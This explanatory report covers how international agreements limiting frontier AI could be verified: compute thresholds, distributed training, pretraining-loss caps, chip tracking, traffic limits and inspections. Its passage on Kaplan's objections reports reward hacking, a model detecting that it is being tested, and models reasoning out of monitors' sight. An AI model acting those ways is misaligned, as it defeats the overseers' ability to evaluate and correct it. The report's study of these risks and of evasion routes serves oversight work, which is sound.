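*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests that much algorithmic progress could continue under an agreement limiting the chips that researchers use. It examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if each research team had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total computing that went into the 2019 model GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computing to test. The experiments behind the transformer, the design on which nearly all language models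 are built, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day.

Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. The computing used for the more demanding improvements was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a typical team would use about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap might then slow research. Barnett suggests combining caps with legal restrictions. But a ban on research into better algorithms would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, since much of the work takes place on a whiteboard or a single server.

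### Where proposed agreements set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals. The strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for AI development. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, allow the largest runs. The last column of the table shows how long it would take before a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be achieved without exceeding each ban's limit.

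| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors it above | Time until today's 10^26-FLOP capability fits (r = 3 / r = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years / 2.6 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | 2.1 years / 1.3 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Fits already |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Fits already |

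Lowering a limit tenfold therefore gains about two years at the historical rate, or 15 months if the computing needed falls sixfold a year. If governments kept lowering the limit to match improvements in algorithms, it would eventually be too low for satellites to help check compliance.

Scher and colleagues' draft also forbids anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Sixteen H100s, the smallest group the draft would monitor, would take about six months to do that much computation.

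Miotti and colleagues also limit speed to 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre to 10^20. These are roughly the speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full power. A speed limit is easier to check from outside than a limit on the total computing used in a training run, because it depends on which chips are installed in a building, not on how they were used. But it would also restrict sites that only run models for customers. Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, is already at 11 times the looser limit.

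### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had usually been too high and that recent gains had come mostly from algorithmic progress. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

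Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. On Kaplan's figures, a rule based only on training compute would miss most of Anthropic's models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

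A regulator can lower a threshold more easily than the parties to a treaty can, because it can order a company to hand over its records and the company faces penalties for lying. Rival states have to rely much more on what they can observe. A patient developer who knew Anthropic's methods might train a model close to the frontier at a site near the limit of what satellite analysts can find.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances, on the theory that every site large enough to use them would be under observation. If frontier models need less computing than Plan A assumed, publishing the methods would also help secret projects.

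The disclosure omits how much computing the largest models used. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's biggest models needed more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods would reduce that to about 10^26. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, a limit of 10^26 FLOP might still cover those models for a while.

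The figures also describe single training runs. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. A newcomer with 10,000 chips would first have to rediscover Anthropic's methods, unless they had stolen them or learned them as an employee.

Computing remains useful as a first filter, as Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind argued in 2025. A company decides roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the same unit applies to every company. But the amount does not measure capability. The reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably added less than 10% to the computing used, yet the score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer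 before answering.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also make a run harder to find by dividing it among many buildings. In ordinary training, the copies of a model exchange results after every update. For a trillion-weight model, each exchange would take 33 minutes over a link of one gigabyte per second, so sending the data for a run with 100,000 updates would take more than six years.

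Newer methods reduce the number of exchanges. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of updates. The sites then average their changes and continue from the same weights. If they averaged once every 500 updates, the run in the example would need 200 exchanges, which would take less than five days in total. Compressing the data would reduce the time further.

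Spreading the work across sites makes training less efficient, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. This loss tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges. Every site must also have enough memory for a whole copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs 16 terabytes, which is the combined memory of 200 H100s.

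Public runs of this kind have been small compared with those of the leading companies. In 2024 contributors on three continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on a trillion tokens of text. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. In 2023 Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, but it owned them all and connected them with a fast network.

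Suppose that splitting a training run of 10^26 FLOP across many sites raised the computing needed by a quarter. Finishing in 290 days would then take 12,500 H100s, or about 63 sites with 200 chips each. Each site would draw a little over 0.2 MW, far too little for a satellite analyst to notice. But every site would need staff, deliveries and a landlord. If each had a 2% chance of being exposed during the run, independently of the others, there would be a 72% chance of at least one being exposed. Investigators who found one might trace its network traffic to the rest.

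Spreading a training run across many sites hides it from satellites, but it would not weaken a treaty that tracked every chip from the factory, because the run would need more chips in total than it would in one place. The treaty would have to add up all the chips working on a run instead of judging each building separately. Falling computing requirements are a more serious problem because fewer missing chips would be enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that training with little communication between chips could run on consumer graphics cards.

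### Measuring the model instead of the computing

Governments and companies could limit what a model can do instead of how much computing it took. A limit of this kind would not need lowering every time algorithms improved. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also published OpenAI's own figures. The loss is

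L = −(1/n) Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the same measure in another form, e^L.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times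 faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, but the trend is uncertain because OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code.

Kaplan thinks loss is a good research tool but objects to using it as a limit for three reasons, the first being that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 机器之心 compares models' losses, as published by OpenAI, with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

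| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became much more capable.

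Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. For example, it could change the last part of pretraining or train the model partly on a task other than predicting the next token. Customers do not buy a model for its loss, so they would not mind. To lower its score on a capabilities index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be very capable but would have infinite loss on ordinary text. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data.

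Finally, Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. With a badly designed reward, a model can learn to maximise its reward instead of doing what its developers wanted. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, misaligned behaviour was rarer in the larger ones, and the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

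The first two objections seem stronger than the third, which rests on four models from one company. Those two support using other measures alongside loss. Larsen and colleagues share several of these concerns but still support Pachocki's proposal as a start. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and that a leak or a change of policy could then release the unused advances all at once. In the meantime, each discovery would reduce the number of chips a secret project needed.

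Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 100, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1 per token, and one that splits it into 150 tokens has a loss of 0.67 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test for all the companies.

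### Access to the laboratory

Outsiders can test the abilities of a released model, but not of one its developer keeps private. By November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. Even for released models, outsiders usually can't measure the pretraining loss, because the version on sale has been through post-training and the company doesn't have to reveal the probabilities behind its answers.

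Kaplan therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. The evaluators would test unreleased models, using pretraining loss as an early warning alongside capability scores and checks on whether models can evade monitoring. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how much AI research Anthropic's models do themselves, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its computing between uses. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

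Rival states that gave each other access on this scale would face the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe. An evaluator who reads training code to check a loss figure also learns the algorithms. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to six each year, a laboratory whose methods are a year ahead can match a rival that has three to six times as many chips. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory could therefore learn enough to make up for much of China's shortage of hardware, and an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory might learn how to train good models on fewer chips.

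## Whether AI can be made checkable by design

An inspector who has to read a company's training code to check one number learns much more than the number. Negotiators of missile treaties had a similar problem, and they sometimes solved it by changing the weapons, or how they counted them, so that outsiders could check a limit without seeing much else.

### Legibility that treaties created

SALT II limited bombers as well as missiles, but the Soviet Union had built tankers and patrol aircraft on the same airframes as its bombers. The treaty distinguished them by "functionally related observable differences", visible features that affected what an aircraft could do, such as the lack of a bomb bay. The United States added curved panels to the wing roots of B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could pick them out.

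Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but radar could track its test flights. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying the largest number tested. The rule overstated some forces, but both sides could apply it without on-site inspections.

An AI treaty could use a similar rule and count each chip as if it spent all its time on restricted training. A site with 10,000 H100s would then count as about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Inspectors would only have to count chips. But a company that used its chips to answer customers' questions would use up its allowance as fast as one that trained models.

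The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*). American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk factory that assembled the SS-25 and could check any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. They X-rayed the second stage inside its closed canister. At missile bases they measured neutrons, because the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. Both methods let inspectors check compliance while revealing little else about the permitted missile.

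All these methods relied on a physical difference that someone could see or measure. Help Net Security contrasts them with checks on military AI, which would require inspectors to confirm what a model will do.

### The dead-zone argument applied to AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable obstacles. They reason as follows.

1. Military AI will look like civilian AI, because any sign of its purpose will be buried in its code.
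2. AI will spread through armed forces and economies, so inspectors who could read the code might learn about many other weapons and products.
3. Agreements fail when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated.
4. So agreements to limit military AI will fail.

The first premise is mostly right. Anduril works with OpenAI, and Lockheed Martin works with Meta, so general-purpose models are already used in military tools. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could restrict the use of weapons data in training large models. But they concede that small models may be good enough for narrow military tasks, and their methods do not reliably cover these. A ban on AI that selects targets would therefore be very hard to check.

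A treaty could limit computing instead of applications. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict the scale of training and some dangerous research, while leaving current, safe applications available. Inspectors would have to tell large training runs from small ones, which is difficult but depends on things they can measure, such as chips, power and network traffic. They would not need to determine whether a model was military or civilian. However, the limit would also stop civilian projects, a much larger sacrifice than giving up one class of missile.

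Vaynman and Volpe's dataset can't show whether this would work, because it leaves out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe would expect chips to fall in the dead zone too, but the lack of treaties on chips isn't evidence that they do, since states have had little reason to want any.

NIPP, an American defence policy institute, objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons were never meant for it. It describes the contest as one over computing, chip factories, talent and energy. States can count some of these inputs, so the objection gives more reason to doubt that they would want a limit than to doubt that they could check one.

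The second premise depends on what inspectors look at. If they only count chips, they learn little about the design of other weapons, because seeing an H100 reveals nothing that its buyers don't already know. Exposing other secrets kept nearby is a bigger risk. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who reads its code or records its traffic could learn about all three.

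The third premise is based on five episodes, one of which produced a treaty. It also assumes that closer monitoring exposes more about the state being inspected. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always make a deal if inspections reveal only whether each is complying, so the forecast for AI depends on how close engineers can come to designing such inspections.

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, is more cautious. It finds only a partial link in past treaties between how dangerous a weapon was and how thoroughly states verified the limits on it. It expects lighter measures, such as monitoring requirements, to transfer to AI more easily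 than intrusive inspections.

### Four tasks for inspectors

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that operators did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips. A careful cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so if they would catch 90% of violations in three of the tasks but only 20% in the fourth, the cheat faces about a 20% chance of being caught. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on declared chips than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

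Early nuclear safeguards had the same weakness and missed Iraq's secret plants. But according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), every weapons programme the safeguards missed came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. Those programmes took years, whereas a hidden collection of chips could finish a training run in months.

Using several methods for the same task raises the chance of catching a violation. Three methods that each have a 50% chance of catching it would together have an 87.5% chance, if their failures were independent. The table lists the main options. Its readiness estimates come from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), and assume that the cheater is a well-funded government.

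| Method | What it can show | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with inspections | Where declared chips are | Location and size of sites | Under a year, given access |
| Timed location signals | That a chip is within a certain distance | Rough location | Two years or more |
| Security features in chips | What code and data a chip used | Possibly only a pass or fail | Serious security problems unsolved |
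| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Traffic, unless trusted devices filter it | Designs; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters | Roughly how much work chips did | When and how hard a site works | Method of analysis incomplete |
| Re-running samples | That declared work took place | Weights and code, inside a guarded cluster | Clusters and some tests still to be developed |
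| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know | Possibly unrelated secrets | Soonest |

### Keeping track of the chips

Under a chip registry, owners report how many chips they have and where, and update the record when they sell any. Inspectors check a random sample in person. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 100 of them. Inspectors who look for 300 chips chosen at random have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If the owner has moved only ten, the chance is 26%. Cameras can monitor the chips between visits, as they do at nuclear plants.

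Scher and Thiergart think new chips would be fairly easy to register, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to register, since millions are in use and no government has tracked them all. A registry could also give an enemy a list of targets, as Iran fears its nuclear declarations would. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

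Chips could also report their own locations. A server sends a signal, the chip replies with a message signed with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A server in Singapore that received such a reply could rule out the Chinese mainland. A chip can delay its reply to seem further away, but it can't seem nearer. The weak point is the key. If someone extracts it from a chip in Shanghai, a computer in Singapore could answer in the chip's place.

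American export controls may produce some of this equipment before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments and exporters could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think these methods could also help monitor future agreements. But export checks apply to chips the United States sells to others. Under a treaty, the United States would have to accept the same checks on chips at home, and China would have to accept them on chips made by Huawei.

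### Checking what the chips do

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Many can already check at start-up that they are loading only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they have both examined and get back only the agreed result. An inspector could use this to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

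A government with physical possession of a chip may be able to break its protections. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some products have improved, including iPhones, which have become much harder to break into. But designers can't usually repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many frontier AI chips. Each government would also have to trust that the other's chip designers had not left a hidden way in.

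Chips could also be designed to slow down unless they regularly received an electronic licence, which would make a secret data centre useless even if nobody found it. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's AI in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rivals are unlikely ever to trust the same chips but can agree to physical inspection. It describes a proposal to use optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fibre-optic cable into two copies, so that each side could study the traffic with its own computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar idea into an outline design for a device that records all the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could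 later compare the record with what the operator declared. The device would not help find undeclared chips.

Limiting the traffic may be simpler than reading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones between groups. Answers to users are short pieces of text, while the updates that copies of a model exchange during training are enormous. At 10 megabytes a second, each group could send about 2.5 million tokens a second, several times what the 72-chip rack in the earlier example produces. But one update for a model with a trillion weights is two terabytes and would take 2.3 days to send. Even if training needed only 200 exchanges, sending the data would take 15 months.

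If a developer compressed the updates to a tenth of their size, those 15 months would fall to about six weeks, so the limit would have to be stricter. The limit would also interfere less with training small models. Still, inspectors would not need to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build the system with minor changes to existing technology.

Inspectors could also use power meters to estimate how much work the chips had done, then subtract the work the operator declared. The remainder should be close to zero, but at a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5% error in the estimate could hide the work of 5,000 chips. In 290 days, those chips could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the computing used by the training run in the earlier examples. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, within a year the same error could hide a whole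 training run of equal capability. More accurate readings might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

Inspectors could check that the declared work is genuine by repeating some of it. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the weights. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, start from the saved weights, run the same code on the same data and see whether they get nearly the same result. If the operator faked 5% of 1,000 intervals, re-running 60 of them would expose the fraud 95% of the time and take 6% of the original computation. If only 1% were fake, the chance would be 45%. A cheat might also design false records to survive a partial re-run, a problem researchers have not fully solved.

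Re-running training requires the weights and the code, which no company would give to a rival. Baker and colleagues propose re-running it in small clusters that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the chips, while the inspected state would control the building and its connections and let out little information beyond a verdict on compliance.

If none of this gives enough assurance, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' draft would have the operator switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because a data centre that is switched off is much easier to understand than one that is running. A government could also offer such evidence without a treaty. Podvig (2025) proposes "demonstrative verification" for disarmament and space security, in which a state tries on its own initiative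 to prove that it is complying.

### Evidence from employees

A secret training run needs people as well as chips. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. They propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. Employees could then report a false declaration privately, perhaps for a reward. Without regular meetings, a government could stop a worried employee from reaching an inspector.

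If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18%. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore keep the group small, and AI systems that write code make this easier. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be involved, such as managers and data centre maintenance staff.

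Employees also make the technical methods harder to cheat. A government that wanted to tamper with a chip design or a power meter would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, lists whistleblower protections alongside hardware and software mechanisms, and warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks.

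### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

*AI Verification* (Harack 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley accepts that technology can let states verify more with less intrusion, but argues that the same advances also help spies. An AI system that can find a forbidden training run in a mass of records can also find other information in them. A series of routine certificates might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the records and study them years later with better software.

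Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences releases less data, which makes its rival less sure that the first state is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival state use this doubt to demand stricter standards. Those standards require more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying. Better analysis speeds up the cycle because each record may then reveal more.

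Suppose a sealed device at a data centre reports once a day whether a declared training run is in progress. The reports contain no code or weights, but they show when each run starts and ends. If a rival knows from satellite images that the site has about 100,000 H100s, it can infer that a 60-day run used roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and guess how ambitious the next model is and when it will appear. Reporting every three months would hide the dates, but the same site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a forbidden run might be over before the report arrived. Daley thinks an alarm that comes after someone has trained and copied a model provides information but is too late to serve as a warning.

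As a remedy, he proposes "filterability," meaning that designers should make evidence of compliance separable from the secrets around it. They would specify what each device could reveal beyond compliance, then test this by querying the device repeatedly and combining the results with other data. They would also limit how long anyone could keep the records and let the inspected state check what had left its territory. The drawback of this last check is that a state that knows exactly what inspectors look for can prepare for it.

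The X-ray machine at Votkinsk suggests that such separation is possible, but it was used to check only one thing about one kind of object, whereas the work done on AI clusters changes constantly. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, and says it is still conjecture that this could work against a hostile government. The feedback loop is also untested, since no AI agreement of this kind exists. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is some evidence for the first half of the loop, and the long test ban dispute is some evidence for the second. During that dispute, opponents of a ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and they assumed this would be easy.

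Filterability would not give governments a reason to agree. Daley assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have no reason to give that warning, however well the devices protected its secrets.

### Preparing before there is a treaty

Researchers from China and Western countries have begun to work on these questions together. The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) on 24 November 2026. The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The methods above fit these categories fairly well, with inspections as oversight, re-run training as proof, and devices built into chips or data centres as infrastructure.

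Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more testing with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop the technology so that both trust it. If only one country designs and tests a device, the other may see it as a means of spying.

Panda and McKeon draw a similar lesson from nuclear history and propose an exchange between verification experts. They advise doing the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely, as the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts did for 20 years before the test ban treaty. Daley doubts there will be that much time with AI and recommends short rounds of testing that experts can revise as the technology changes.

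*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a formal reason to hurry. In Gan's model of a pause in frontier AI, chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a state that cheats later can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. Cheaper monitoring prolongs the pause but doesn't keep it from ending. In one of Gan's calculations, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to nearly 32 months.

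Spending on these methods has been small. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, which attach to AI chips and monitor them. At the price they use for an H100 chip, that sum would buy about 140 of them.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new dialogue between the two governments on AI as a formal result. When Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared, the United States had issued no matching statement. AI was again on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

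In July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Inspectors would therefore have no common limit to verify.

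Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding. By Scher and Thiergart's estimates, a year would be enough to set up a chip registry if governments allowed inspectors in, but too short to develop and install secure devices that monitor what the chips are doing.
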